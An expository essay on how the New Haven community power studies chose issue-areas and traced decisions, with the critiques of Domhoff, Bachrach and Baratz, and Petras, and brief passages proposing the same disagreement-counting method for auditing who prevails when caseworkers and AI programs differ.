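# How the New Haven studies chose issues and traced decisions, and how the method could audit disagreements between people and AI systems

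## The question the New Haven studies set out to answer

The New Haven studies investigated political power in New Haven, Connecticut. The political scientist Robert Dahl carried them out at Yale University in the late 1950s with two graduate students, Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger. The researchers asked who actually decided public matters in a city where nearly every adult could vote but money, schooling and social standing were far from equal. They picked a few fields of policy, reconstructed the main decisions in each, and counted whose proposals succeeded and who blocked the proposals of others. Scholars have argued about the results ever since. The method might now also be used to record who prevails when people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems favor different outcomes.

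*Who Governs?* (Dahl, 1961) compares several answers that earlier writers had given to the question. Some held that competing parties govern, with the consent of the voters who choose between them. Others saw parties as collections of interest groups and thought the real contest was among those groups. A view going back to Machiavelli gave the most important role to the skillful politician, who bends parties, groups and elites to his purposes. A more pessimistic theory described rootless masses and the demagogues who exploit them. Many scholars believed that a social and economic elite governed behind a democratic facade. This last view had a large following in the United States by the 1950s, due in large part to two books.

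### Hunter's Atlanta and Mills's power elite

The first was *Community Power Structure* (1953), the sociologist Floyd Hunter's study of Atlanta, which he thinly disguised as "Regional City". Hunter had run a neighborhood club for boys there until 1948, when his employers fired him for letting the presidential candidate Henry Wallace use a room for a speech against segregation. According to *Atlanta*, by G. William Domhoff, a sociologist who defends Hunter's work, Hunter collected lists of prominent people in business, government, civic life and "society", 175 names in all, and asked 14 well-informed residents to pick the top leaders from them. He kept the 40 people with the most votes and interviewed 27 of them, asking who mattered most in the city, how well they knew one another, and what the two biggest issues were. Political scientists later named this the reputational method because it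 relies on what informants believe about who is powerful.

Most of the people it identified were owners, top executives and corporate lawyers of the big banks, department stores and other firms. They lived in the same neighborhood, joined the same clubs and sat on one another's boards. Hunter concluded that a new policy usually began in talk among friends at lunch or at a club, then went round other business circles and private discussion groups. The public heard of it only once the main points were settled, often as a proposal from the Chamber of Commerce. Domhoff points out that Hunter saw several overlapping "crowds" in Atlanta and doubted that they formed a single pyramid. The bankers might lead on one matter and the utility executives on another. Even so, Hunter's general conclusion, in passages that the political theorist Steven Lukes reproduces in *Power* (2005), was that the top leaders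 agreed on most big questions and that the bulk of the population had no voice in policy.

C. Wright Mills, also a sociologist, made a similar argument about the whole country in *The Power Elite* (1956). His elite consisted of the people who ran the large corporations, the federal executive and the armed forces. Whether these people made a particular decision mattered less to Mills than that they held positions that allowed them to, because their failure to act might have greater consequences than anything they did. Domhoff (2007), in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research*, identifies two kinds of evidence in the book: the corporate rich held an outsized share of private wealth and income, and of the top posts in the executive branch.

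### Dahl's test

Dahl thought that neither man had shown what he asserted. His reply, *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), starts from a weakness in the form of the theory. Suppose the visible leaders of a town turn out not to be a ruling elite. A believer can always say that hidden leaders stand behind them. If the hidden leaders turn out not to rule either, there may be others behind those, and so on without end. No finding could ever count against a theory that anyone can rescue in this way. Dahl therefore laid down three conditions for a strict test, which Lukes quotes in full. In paraphrase:

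1. The supposed ruling elite is a definite group, whose members the researcher can identify.
2. The researcher has a fair sample of important political decisions on which this group wanted something different from any other group that might plausibly rule.
3. On those decisions the group regularly got its way.

The first condition requires the researcher to say who the elite are and stick to that answer, which rules out proposing ever more hidden leaders. The second condition is the most important. If the bankers, the mayor and the unions all want a highway and the city builds it, the highway is no evidence that bankers rule, because everyone else got what they wanted too. Only a case in which the bankers wanted one thing and others wanted another can show whether the bankers rule or merely agree with everyone else. The third condition guards against making too much of a single victory.

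By this standard, Hunter had shown who had a reputation for power, and Mills had shown who had the means to exercise it. Dahl wanted to see people using those means. A rich man, for example, may spend his money on paintings and leave politicians alone. The sociologist Dennis Wrong agreed with Dahl in *Democracy's Power Structure*, a 1962 review of *Who Governs?*, and called confusing potential with actual power perhaps the most common basic error in the field.

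Critics quickly found weaknesses in the test. It requires open disagreements, so it reveals little about a group strong enough to keep disagreements from arising, which was close to what Mills had in mind. Domhoff adds that politicians routinely claim credit and obscure what they did, so a researcher who arrives soon after a decision may not be able to tell who won without archives or later confessions.

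The political scientist M. Kent Jennings repeated Hunter's exercise in Atlanta and, in a 1964 book, reported a list that included 23 of Hunter's top 27 names. Jennings also traced decisions, and found that most of the people with a reputation for influence had exercised it on one or more issues. Clarence Stone, another political scientist, then studied Atlanta's urban renewal from 1950 to 1970 and found downtown business deeply involved, with a mayor who kept to the background. Domhoff, a partisan in the dispute, calls this a complete vindication of Hunter. The restudies support two narrower conclusions. Reputation is a better guide to influence than Dahl's circle allowed, and tracing decisions does not automatically lead to the finding that business is weak. In Atlanta it showed that business had a large role, but what it would show in New Haven was an open question.

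### The city and the three books

New Haven's population fell from 164,443 in 1950 to 152,048 in 1960, according to census figures reprinted by the city. Middle-class families were leaving for the suburbs along the new highways, and the skilled manufacturing on which the city had grown was in a slump. In 1957 the fifty largest property owners, less than one-sixteenth of one percent of the taxpayers, held nearly a third of the assessed value of all real estate. Most were corporations, including the electric and telephone companies and Olin Mathieson, which had bought the old Winchester firearms works. Yale ranked only tenth because much of its land was exempt from tax. Half the families in the city had lived on less than about $2,700 in 1949, and more than one in five on less than $1,000. About one adult in six had gone to college.

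Elections were honest by Dahl's account, and two parties fought them closely. According to the local magazine Daily Nutmeg, Richard Lee, a Democrat, lost the race for mayor in 1949, lost again by two votes in 1951, and won in 1953. During the research, he was rebuilding the city center with federal money.

Dahl chose New Haven because it was nearby, it had a long and well-recorded political history, and its parties had competed for generations. He conceded that this party competition and Lee's unusually vigorous leadership made the city untypical, but argued that this made it better suited to the study of democratic politics. Proximity also had a drawback. Wrong observed that Dahl was a respected Yale professor and Lee a former Yale employee, which helped Dahl gain access to the people he was studying. Wrong did not think this invalidated the findings, though the university was itself a considerable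 power in the city.

The research ran from 1957 to 1959 and produced three books. Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) presents the findings on New Haven and the theory of democracy he built on them. Polsby's *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963) reviews the methods of earlier studies of American towns, including Hunter's, and argues that their evidence did not support their conclusions. Wolfinger's *The Politics of Progress* (1974) recounts particular decisions, especially those on redevelopment and a new city charter, in more detail than Dahl's book had room for.

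### The procedure and Dahl's answer

An issue-area is a field of public policy, such as the schools, within which the researcher groups decisions and compares influence. A person has direct influence in an issue-area, in Dahl's working sense, by successfully initiating proposals or vetoing those of others. The few people with a great deal of direct influence are the leaders. The subleaders are several hundred people in lesser posts who help the leaders and have some influence of their own. Ordinary citizens have little or no direct influence, but most have a moderate amount of indirect influence, because elected leaders consider what voters will accept. The political scientist David Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, counts six different working measures of influence in *Who Governs?* and complains that the critics have focused on one, the tally of initiations and vetoes. However,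 the comparison of leaders across issue-areas is based on that measure.

Leaders respond to what citizens want but also shape it, and Dahl doubted that direct evidence could separate the two. He argued instead from the pattern of leadership, so it mattered whether the same people led in every issue-area. If they do, and they agree with one another, citizens get their information and cues from a single source, and leaders can pool their resources to persuade or coerce them. Citizens hear other views when the leaders differ from one area to the next and quarrel, and one group of leaders can then counter another.

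The researchers chose three issue-areas (urban redevelopment, the public schools and party nominations) and picked out the most important decisions in each. They traced each decision through interviews, records and observation to learn who had proposed, opposed, changed and settled it. They then scored the participants, counting a success when a person's proposal was adopted or they blocked someone else's, and a defeat when their proposal failed or they tried to block someone else's and could not. Finally, they compared the leaders in the three areas with one another and with two lists of the city's elites: the Social Notables, drawn from the guest lists of debutante balls, and the Economic Notables, the leading business people and property owners.

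Dahl concluded that no single elite governed New Haven. A few leaders had most of the direct influence in each issue-area, but they were mostly different people from one area to another. The main exception was the mayor, who held together what Dahl called an executive-centered coalition, an alliance of varied groups under an elected chief. The Economic Notables had influence on some matters, but much less than their wealth would suggest. Dahl explained this pattern through the city's history. Until about 1840, inequalities were cumulative, in that the same small circle of old Protestant families had the money, education, social standing and public offices. Self-made industrialists then took over the wealth and the offices, and politicians from immigrant families later won the offices through their popularity with voters. By the 1950s, inequalities were still large but dispersed, with different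 people rich in different resources. Dahl did not consider this equality, and he wrote that the end of elite rule had not brought rule by the people.

He also addressed the suspicion that a hidden elite ran the city. Researchers in other cities had found their supposedly secret rulers without much trouble. In New Haven, none of the fifty prominent participants his team interviewed even hinted at such a group, and the team found no trace of one in several years of inquiry. This is reasonable evidence against a conspiracy, but weaker evidence against the kind of influence that needs no conspiracy, where officials know what large investors will tolerate and plan accordingly.

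Other doubts concern how much Dahl's answer covers. Wrong thought that Dahl had studied municipal government more than the community's power structure, since private decisions such as where to put a factory can matter as much to a city as anything its officials do. Clarence Stone and Robert Whelan, in *Through A Glass Darkly*, find that Dahl tested only part of his theory and assumed, among other things, that politics is largely independent of the economy. An essay in The American Prospect focuses on race. Dahl expected Black residents to rise through politics much as the Irish and Italians had, but the essayist, who grew up with New Haven politics in the 1970s, saw racial inequalities there that were cumulative after all.

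### People and AI systems

Anyone who wants to know whether people still decide the matters in which AI systems take part has a problem of evidence much like Dahl's. Suppose a program in a welfare office recommends granting or refusing each claim, and a caseworker signs the decision. Under the rules, the caseworker decides, but holding an office had never settled who governed New Haven. The program may have processed far more files than any caseworker could read. That experience is a resource, like wealth, and someone still has to find out how it affects decisions. One could ask the staff who really decides, as Hunter asked his informants, and get a useful but second-hand answer.

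Under Dahl's test, the investigator looks at cases in which the caseworker and the program favored different outcomes and checks which of the two the final decision followed. (A program "favored" an outcome if it recommended it or acted to bring it about; the word doesn't imply that the program has wishes.) The many claims on which both agreed, like the highway that everybody wanted, don't show which of them had more influence. The investigator would also separate disputes by issue-area, as Dahl did. Caseworkers might prevail in most disputes over refusals while the program prevails in nearly all disputes over which claims to investigate for fraud, and a single total would hide the difference.

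The old objection also applies here. If a caseworker would have granted a claim but signs the program's recommended refusal without comment, auditors have no disagreement to count.

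## Choosing which issues and decisions to study

Before tracing any decision, Dahl's team chose three issue-areas on its own judgment, then relied on participants to tell it which decisions within those areas had mattered most. Critics have often treated these two choices as one. Domhoff, in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, objects that Dahl selected his issues arbitrarily, without asking business leaders or knowledgeable observers what mattered in the city. The political scientist James Petras (1970), in *Aseptic Neutrality*, makes nearly the opposite objection, that Dahl let informants' opinions settle which issues were important. Domhoff's objection concerns the choice of issue-areas, and Petras's concerns the choice of decisions within them.

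### Why redevelopment, schools and nominations

Dahl wanted issue-areas that cut across a wide variety of interests and participants. One question guiding *Who Governs?* was whether the same people make different kinds of decisions, and studying three closely related areas could not have answered it. If the team had studied zoning, building permits and property taxes, the same landowners would probably have appeared in all three because they cared about all three, whether or not they had any say in other city affairs.

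There were also separate reasons to study each area. Under urban redevelopment, cities used federal money to buy and clear land they classed as slums, then resold it to developers, businesses and universities. The sums were large and business had an interest in the results, so this was where one would most expect an economic elite to influence decisions. The public schools were the largest item in the city budget, at between a quarter and a third of all spending, and most citizens dealt with them at some point in their lives. Party nominations determined who could reach office, because voters in a two-party city choose between candidates whom others have already picked.

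Redevelopment was important in New Haven. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, cites a 1966 measure of program size on which the city scored about $790 per resident, compared with an average of about $54 for all cities. This supports Dahl's decision to study redevelopment. However, it also makes one of his three areas very unusual, so findings about who led the program may not apply to cities that did little rebuilding.

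### The decisions on the list

Within redevelopment and the schools, the researchers looked for the decisions since about 1950 that participants considered the most important. Appendix B of *Who Governs?* names eight in each area. Those in redevelopment were:

1. creating the Redevelopment Agency, the city body that ran the program;
2. building and extending the Oak Street Connector, a highway into downtown;
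3. redeveloping the Oak Street area;
4. creating the Citizens Action Commission, a large advisory committee on which many business leaders sat;
5. redeveloping the Church Street area, in the downtown business district;
6. redeveloping the Wooster Square area;
7. the Long Wharf project, on land by the harbor;
8. negotiations between the city and a jeweler named Savitt over the price of his property.

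Those in public education were:

1. selling the old high schools to Yale and building two new ones;
2. a proposal to change the procedures for promotions;
3. major appointments, particularly that of an assistant superintendent for secondary education;
4. an eye-testing program;
5. a proposed "ratio plan" for salaries;
6. school budgets;
7. a proposal to deal with juvenile delinquency;
8. proposals to spend more on school libraries.

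For party nominations, the team took the contests in both parties for the seven elections from 1945 to 1957.

The entries differ greatly in size. Rebuilding Church Street changed the center of the city, while the last redevelopment entry was a dispute over the value of one merchant's property. School budgets are a single entry, although the city had to settle a new one every year. If each entry counts equally, the tally depends on how finely the researcher divides events into entries. Splitting Church Street into its separate land purchases, contracts and votes would have credited whoever dominated that project with many more successes, even though nobody had done anything different.

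Some entries could also have gone on a different list. The sale of the high schools is listed under education, but Domhoff treats Yale's purchase of a high school, whose land the university wanted for a new undergraduate college, as part of its financial backing for redevelopment. Moving the sale to the redevelopment list would have added another decision there in which Yale had a direct part, and removed one of the few large transactions from the education list. The choice of list matters because Dahl's main comparison was between the leaders of different areas.

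The period studied has a similar effect. According to Domhoff, the eight school decisions fell between 1953 and 1959, and Lee took office at the start of 1954, so nearly all the evidence on schools comes from one energetic mayor's time in office. It can show that Lee and his appointees led in those years, but it is a poor basis for judging how involved New Haven's mayors usually were in the schools.

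### Polsby's criteria

Relying on participants has a built-in limit. People who took part in a decision can say which decisions loomed largest to them, but someone who never got a hearing on a matter was not a participant and had no chance to name it. In *Community Power and Political Theory*, Polsby offered a standard that does not depend on anyone's recollection. A researcher can rank issues by:

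1. how many people the outcome affects;
2. how many different kinds of community resources the outcome distributes;
3. how large an amount of those resources it distributes;
4. how drastically it changes the existing distribution.

The eye-testing program does well on the first criterion, since it could reach every schoolchild, but badly on the other three. The Savitt negotiation does badly on all four, though it may have been dramatic for those involved. Church Street ranks high on all four. The criteria would keep most of the redevelopment decisions on the published lists and cast doubt on several of the school decisions.

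However, Polsby gave no weights for these criteria, so there is no rule for comparing a small benefit to everyone with a large loss to a few hundred families. He also didn't say how high an issue must rank to count as important. Wolfinger, who was on Polsby's side in the wider dispute, acknowledged that neither Polsby nor Andrew McFarland, a political scientist who suggested four more criteria in 1969, provided a threshold. Without one, two researchers can apply the same criteria in good faith and produce different lists of important issues.

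### Whether one can tell key issues from routine ones

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized this weakness in 1962. Polsby had recommended studying issues that people generally agree are significant. They asked who had to agree, and how a researcher could judge whether the agreement was reliable. They thought Polsby had repeated the fault he found in Hunter, who relied on local reputation to identify leaders. Polsby would rely on it to identify issues. Dahl had required that a key issue involve real disagreement between groups, but groups also disagree about trivial matters. A researcher can find such disputes in practically any town, see different people winning them, and conclude that power is widely spread.

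Bachrach and Baratz instead proposed that, before choosing issues, the researcher study the community's dominant values, customs and institutions and ask which groups these favor. An issue is key if it challenges those values or the established rules, and routine otherwise. Suppose a city has always left displaced tenants to find new homes for themselves. A dispute over which block to clear first would be routine, but a demand that landlords pay to rehouse their tenants would be a key issue, even if it attracted less attention. Bachrach and Baratz also had in mind nondecisions, in which a grievance never becomes an issue.

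Wolfinger replied, mainly on practical grounds, that the data for such a study are hard or impossible to obtain and do not support sensible conclusions about power even when gathered. He pointed out that Bachrach and Baratz's book on Baltimore, *Power and Poverty* (1970), does not give even a fragmentary account of how the city distributed public benefits and burdens, although they had made that a starting point for research. Another worry is logical, because a researcher who first decides whose interests the system favors, and then studies only issues that threaten those interests, has answered much of the question before examining any decisions.

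Local opinion doesn't always lead to trivial issues, either. Wolfinger mentions a study of Seattle by Delbert Miller, who used Hunter's reputational method and found a "power structure" of big businessmen. Miller reported that the most important issue decided during his research was a proposed right-to-work law, which would have barred employers and unions from requiring union membership as a condition of employment. Most of the leading figures favored it but were afraid to do so in public, and it failed. The reputed rulers had lost on an issue central to relations between employers and unions. This case counts against the charge that choosing issues by local opinion confines researchers to matters the powerful don't care about, though it doesn't establish that locals can identify the important issues in every city.

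Bachrach and Baratz were right that judging an issue's importance requires some standard other than what participants say. That standard may not have to be a full prior analysis of whom the system favors. Polsby's fourth criterion, how much an outcome changes who has what, already ranks many of the challenges they had in mind as important. But it cannot rank a demand that nobody has raised, because there is no outcome to measure.

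### Issues the notables may not have cared about

Domhoff's objections are more specific to New Haven. He argues that nominations are a procedure for filling posts, not a policy. Two rivals for the same nomination may intend to do much the same things in office. To show that nominations were a relevant issue area, Dahl needed to show that the choice of nominee affected policy and that business had reason to care about it. Domhoff sees no evidence that business had such a reason, since it could reach the Democratic mayor through campaign contributions and personal contact.

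Dahl's own account of redevelopment gives a reason to treat nominations as an important area. He wrote that the Economic Notables could not agree on a program or carry one through under a Republican mayor who was anxious to keep their support. Redevelopment advanced under Lee, a Democrat whom most of them had at first opposed. If Lee made that much difference, so did the nomination that put him on the ballot. Domhoff instead attributes the timing to changes in federal law and to decisions by the state's supreme court and highway authorities. The case for treating nominations as important therefore depends on Dahl's explanation of why redevelopment took off.

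Domhoff also argues that the notables' absence from party office may reveal little about their influence, because both parties required their leaders to live in the city and most of the notables lived in the suburbs. Bachrach and Baratz had already made a similar complaint, and Wolfinger had replied that about a third of the notables lived in New Haven. There were 445 Social and Economic Notables, counting the 24 who were on both lists only once, so close to 150 would have met the requirement. That is more than enough to fill the top posts in two local parties. The rule therefore cannot fully explain why the notables played so little part in nominations, though a fair comparison would count only those who lived in the city when assessing their share of party posts.

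Studying the schools raises the question of whether the notables had a motive to influence them. Dahl observed that most Social Notables and many Economic Notables living in the city sent their children to private schools, and that their interest in the public ones was usually slight. Domhoff concludes that decisions about eye tests and promotions have no bearing on whether business ruled. Business wanted a low tax bill from the schools, and it could pursue this through the Board of Finance, which the mayor appointed. Wolfinger answers that people qualified as Economic Notables by controlling property in New Haven, which gave them a stake in its politics wherever they lived.

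That stake was real, but it was mostly in taxes. It gave a property owner a reason to care about the school budget and perhaps about salaries, but hardly any reason to care who became assistant superintendent. A better defense of including the schools is that Dahl was asking two questions. He wanted to know who led in the main fields of city government, and he had to study the schools for that because they took so much of the money and mattered to so many voters. He also wanted to know whether a business elite ruled, and the test he had set in 1958 required decisions on which that elite wanted something different from everyone else. The notables' absence from most school decisions is weak evidence on the second question. It does count against any claim that one group directed everything important in the city, but that is a stronger claim than Domhoff makes.

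Of the three areas, only redevelopment has undisputed relevance to business. Dahl's conclusion that the Economic Notables had limited influence therefore depends on redevelopment much more than the even division into three areas suggests.

### Jobs, race and housing

Petras, like Wrong, objected that Dahl had left out private decisions, especially those affecting jobs, income and economic growth. Dahl thus took the economic structure as given, much as the politicians he interviewed did. Petras adds that this omission distorts the record of the decisions Dahl did study. He writes that corporations had been considering leaving New Haven, and that the politicians designed redevelopment to keep them. In a tally of proposals, the mayor counts as the program's initiator. On Petras's reading, the mayor was adapting to a decision that firms had made or threatened to make, which the tally omits.

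A pluralist can reply that Dahl asked who governed the city, and that a company deciding whether to stay or leave is not governing in that sense. This is a legitimate way to limit a study if the conclusion is limited in the same way. Wolfinger reports a fact relevant to the rest of Petras's argument. At the end of 1963, fourteen years after the federal program began, 29 percent of cities with between 100,000 and 250,000 people had no redevelopment project in its execution phase. New Haven was not the only city of its size that feared losing employers. If that fear were enough to produce a program like Lee's, one would expect fewer of these cities to have had no project at that stage. Local leadership seems to have made some difference to how cities responded, even if the firms had created the problem.

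Petras also objects to starting the count in the recent past. Suppose that over a century owners have acquired factories worth $100 million and general acceptance of their right to run them, and a union then wins a raise of five cents. A tally of current decisions would show one success for the union and one defeat for the owners, even though the owners still have the factories and the right to run them. Dahl would treat the factories as a resource and would say that current disputes show how effectively the owners can use it. That is a reasonable way to study influence over the next decision, but it cannot show how much earlier victories have narrowed the range of current disputes. Polsby's fourth criterion therefore deserves more weight than a simple count gives it.

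Later events made race the most conspicuous omission. The political theorist Peter Morriss, in *Power in New Haven* (1972), notes that Black residents are almost absent from Dahl's book, and that most of the important issues of the early 1960s concerned their treatment. His examples are busing pupils to desegregate schools and a dispute over integrating housing estates. Morriss also questions how much choice redevelopment offered. Drawing on the urban planner Charles Abrams, he argues that the federal Housing Act in practice encouraged building for business and expensive housing. If so, the federal government had already tilted the program away from the poor before New Haven decided which areas to rebuild.

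There were signs of the racial conflict when Dahl's team did its research. In a block-by-block study cited by Petras, Bulkeley Smith found that the number of blocks where non-white residents made up 10 to 49 percent of the population rose from 28 in 1940 to 62 in 1950, with many of the new ones in the poorest areas. Smith concluded that the city's segregated districts were growing. Dahl had written that discrimination was declining, and that Black residents were among the most active groups in campaigns and elections. His defenders can still say that the team finished its research in 1959 and could not have studied disputes that came to a head later, and that a study of local influence may take federal law as fixed and ask what local people did within it.

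Dahl described an open dispute over housing and race but did not include it in his list of decisions. A businessman named Lebov planned to put up metal houses in a working-class, largely Italian and all-white neighborhood. According to Petras, the houses were meant for poor Black families. The white residents organized, won the support of politicians and stopped the project. Dahl used the episode to illustrate how ordinary citizens enter politics when something threatens them, while Petras calls it an example of a caste system. Both readings fit the facts. If housing had been an issue-area, Dahl would have credited the residents with a successful veto, which would have strengthened his case that influence was dispersed. The score would have left out the families who lost the chance of a home, unless the researchers had also recorded whom each outcome harmed.

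Some later researchers relied less on a few areas by covering many more disputes. The political scientist Paul Schumaker, in *Critical Pluralism, Democratic Performance, and Community Power*, analyzed 29 issues that arose in Lawrence, Kansas, between 1977 and 1987. With that many issues, one odd choice distorts the findings less. But a study with more issues still misses private decisions and unheard complaints if the researcher collects only matters that reached the public agenda.

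### How far the choice can move the result

In a hypothetical example, two researchers study a business association in the same city. One traces 16 decisions about schools and party nominations, and the other traces 16 about property taxes and downtown land use.

| Issue-area | Decisions traced | Association took a side | Association got its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Party nominations | 8 | 2 | 1 |
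| Property taxes | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Downtown land use | 8 | 7 | 4 |

Both researchers count correctly, but the first finds that the association won 2 of 16 decisions and calls it a minor player, while the second finds that it won 9 of 16 and calls it the strongest group in town.

Most of the gap comes from how often the association took part. It won two of the three disputes it joined in the first study (67 percent) and nine of the 15 it joined in the second (60 percent). Three disputes are too few to support a reliable percentage, but nothing here suggests that the association was weaker when it took a side on schools or nominations. It usually stayed out of those disputes. Reporting only the disputes it joined would create a different bias, because a cautious group may avoid fights it expects to lose. Readers need to know how many decisions were traced, how many the group joined and how many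 it won.

Pooling the four areas gives 11 wins in 32, about a third. That is a sensible compromise only if eight decisions about schools should count for as much as eight about taxes. Nothing in the data supports that assumption, and a resident with children and no property might well reject it.

### What to write down before the tracing begins

Researchers who repeat the procedure, in a city or in an office that uses AI systems, should choose the issues and write down their choices before learning who won. They should first record the question they want to answer. To test whether a particular group rules, they should note what each side stood to gain or lose and the evidence of its preferences. A survey of who leads in different fields needs issues that matter to different people, including some that the suspected rulers ignore.

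The researcher then needs a list of candidates that goes beyond what participants remember. Council minutes and newspapers will supply most of it. Petitions, lawsuits and complaints to officials can add matters on which people sought a hearing and did not get one, and records of plant closings or large layoffs can add private decisions with public effects. Polsby's criteria become usable at this stage if the researcher attaches figures to them. The researcher might include, for instance, every matter that affected more than a thousand households or more than one percent of the city budget, and any that would have forced a group of residents from their homes. Critics can dispute the figures, but they can also see what a different threshold would have included.

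The plan should also set the dates the study covers, preferably spanning more than one administration, and define what counts as a single decision. A budget might count once a year, and a redevelopment project once for its approval and again for each major change. If a matter belongs to two areas, like the sale of the high schools, the plan should say which area it goes in, or the team should repeat the count with it in the other area. If more candidates qualify than the team can trace, choosing among them at random keeps the researchers from favoring dramatic cases or those whose participants are easiest to interview. The team should publish which candidates it left out and why, so that a critic who thinks housing belonged in the study can trace the housing decisions and redo the count.

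## Gathering evidence on how a decision was made

Dahl's team used interviews, a year of observation in City Hall, official records and newspapers to reconstruct the decisions on its list. It also ran surveys, which were better for describing the people in city politics than for tracing particular events.

### Interviews with participants

According to *Who Governs?*, the team interviewed 46 active participants in 1957 and 1958, for up to six hours each. Dahl conducted nearly all the interviews. The team recorded some and wrote up others from notes.

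Domhoff has published parts of the interview transcripts. In one, Dahl first asks a businessman which redevelopment decisions were critical and whether they were made before the program officially started. The businessman thought they were, without the public realizing it. Dahl asked Edward Logue, the lawyer who ran redevelopment for Mayor Lee, narrower questions: when he had met a bank about rebuilding Church Street, and what role the Citizens Action Commission had played. Logue dated the meeting to the spring of 1956 and named at least seven people who had known of the plan, including bankers, the dean of Yale's law school and a local Democratic leader, which council minutes would not have shown.

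An interview can capture only what someone remembers and is willing to tell, and parts of a recording may be unusable. Domhoff reports that the tape became too unclear to transcribe while Ralph Taylor, the redevelopment director, was explaining to Dahl why Senator Prescott Bush of Connecticut had been so helpful in Washington. Notes are riskier than recordings because the note-taker decides on the spot what matters, and nobody can later recover the rest.

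The choice of whom to interview also affects the result. Tansey (2007), in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing*, argues for choosing interviewees deliberately rather than at random. A random sample of New Haven residents would almost certainly have missed the handful of people who met at the bank. But a researcher who looks for active participants will tend to find those who succeeded, and they will suggest others like themselves. Domhoff identifies Lee and Logue as Dahl's main informants on redevelopment.

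Lee told Dahl, for example, that an industrialist had refused to chair the Citizens Action Commission, calling the project too ambitious and Lee too young. Lee offered this as proof of the resistance he faced. Domhoff found no indication that Dahl had interviewed the industrialist, who died before Domhoff could ask him. A former director of the Chamber of Commerce recalled that the man, born in 1880, was by then so inactive in business that the director barely knew him. Dahl therefore had only Lee's account of the conversation, and even if Lee reported it accurately, it was weak evidence about businessmen in general.

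One remedy is to interview people on every side of a decision. Widner's *Descriptive Accuracy in Interview-Based Case Studies* draws on a Princeton University program that writes case studies of government reform. Its researchers interview the decision-makers, their deputies, the people they dealt with, and their critics. In New Haven, that would have meant giving displaced shopkeepers and tenants as much attention as the officials who moved them.

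### A year in City Hall

Wolfinger spent a year in two City Hall posts in 1957 and 1958. He could watch officials bargain before anyone knew how a matter would end, so hindsight was less likely to distort the account. Some of what he learned was confidential, and Dahl used it to check what people said in interviews.

The check worked best for decisions still in progress. If an official misdescribed a negotiation that Wolfinger was watching, Dahl had reason to doubt that official's account of earlier years too. But Wolfinger could not observe anything that happened before he arrived, including the planning of the first redevelopment project.

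Wolfinger's position also affected what he could see. A person working near the mayor sees him telephone a banker but not the bankers agreeing among themselves on what they will accept, so the mayor will look like the source of most of the activity. An observer who depends on officials for access may also start giving them the benefit of the doubt. A second observer, at the Chamber of Commerce or with a neighborhood group, would have made these biases easier to detect. Part of Wolfinger's evidence was also confidential, so readers had to trust the team's use of it.

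### Documents and surveys

Official records and newspaper files supply dates, votes and the wording of proposals, and they can also correct memories. Later accounts often portrayed Lee's 1953 campaign as a call to rebuild the city, but Domhoff read the detailed coverage in the Journal-Courier, a local newspaper, and found no sign of this. If anything, the incumbent had talked more about renewal than Lee had.

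Public documents usually record a proposal only once its backers are ready to announce it. If the mayor has already dropped the part that a landowner objected to, the minutes show a unanimous vote but not the objection. Private records can fill some of these gaps. Those of the Chamber and Yale later revealed an earlier interest in redevelopment than Dahl's informants had described. But organizations also overstate their influence in writing. In August 1950 the Chamber's newsletter reported that the aldermen had created the Redevelopment Agency shortly after hearing from the Chamber, which invited readers to assume that the Chamber had prompted the decision.

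The team mailed a questionnaire to 1,063 officeholders, but this largely failed, so they replaced it with 288 interviews. In 1959 they surveyed the city's voters and completed 525 of 818 planned interviews, or 64 percent. According to *New Haven Community Study, 1959* (Dahl and Flanigan, 1984), the team sampled each ward in proportion to its number of registered voters, taking names at regular intervals from the ward's registration list after a random start. If someone had died or left the city, the team picked a replacement from the same ward.

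This design deliberately underrepresented adults who did not vote. If the people who could not or would not be interviewed were also less interested in politics, the survey would have exaggerated public involvement further. It is still useful evidence of how registered voters viewed local leaders, how often they had contact with them and whether they thought they could affect local problems, but it cannot show who first proposed clearing a particular street.

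### Where a decision begins and ends

A reconstruction needs a starting date, and the choice of date can determine who gets credit. Lee told Dahl that redevelopment in New Haven "began in February of '55", the month Logue took charge of it. Domhoff considers this extremely misleading. The first project cleared Oak Street, a poor neighborhood between Yale's main campus and its medical school. The project's history has at least three plausible starting dates.

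| Start date | What happened | Who appears to have initiated the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | A plan for the city assigns the area to institutional uses | Maurice Rotival, a planner who taught at Yale, and the City Plan Commission |
| October 1951 | The Redevelopment Agency discusses the area with Yale | The agency, under a Republican mayor |
| February 1955 | Logue takes charge and the city reworks its federal application | Lee and Logue |

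A researcher who starts tracing a decision early credits the planners, while one who starts late credits the people who carried out the plan. Dahl knew of the earlier plans but started late because little had come of them. He attributed this to their cost, the lack of a political process for reaching agreement, and officials who saw more to lose than to gain by pushing. Cities commission many plans that they never use, and it would be odd to credit every planner with influence over whatever someone eventually builds on the site.

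Domhoff answers that the city carried out almost exactly what the architect Douglas Orr had recommended for Oak Street in 1944. The resemblance suggests that Orr's plan had an influence, but two competent planners looking at the same map might reach the same conclusion independently. Better evidence would show that the later officials had used the earlier work. Logue provided some evidence of this when Dahl's team asked how he had chosen the area for the next project, Church Street. He called it an easy decision for anyone familiar with the city's planning in early 1955. This suggests that older plans guided the choice of site, though not that the project would have gone ahead without him.

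Political scientists now use the term process tracing for explaining a case by testing evidence about the steps that led to its outcome. Bennett and Checkel (2012), in *Process Tracing*, acknowledge that there is no infallible way to decide how far back to go, but think researchers can make defensible choices. In a study like Dahl's, the researcher could separately record the earliest traceable proposal, any later revival of it, and the first formal step toward adoption. Comparing an analysis that starts early with one that starts late would then show whether the leading figures change. The same rule for choosing a starting point should apply in every issue-area. If the researcher traces school decisions from the first board meeting but redevelopment from a planner's first sketch, differences between the leaders may come only from the different starting points.

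The end date needs similar care because it can change who appears to have won. Yale had hoped to build apartments on part of the Oak Street land, but lost the 1957 auction to another bidder. A researcher who stops at the auction would record a loss for Yale. But Yale's president, Whitney Griswold, told Dahl that the university had won "two-thirds of the battle anyway", because someone else would build the housing it needed. The researcher should at least note what each side wanted from the project, so that readers can see that Yale lost the contract but still expected the housing to be built.

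### Participants, proposals and dates

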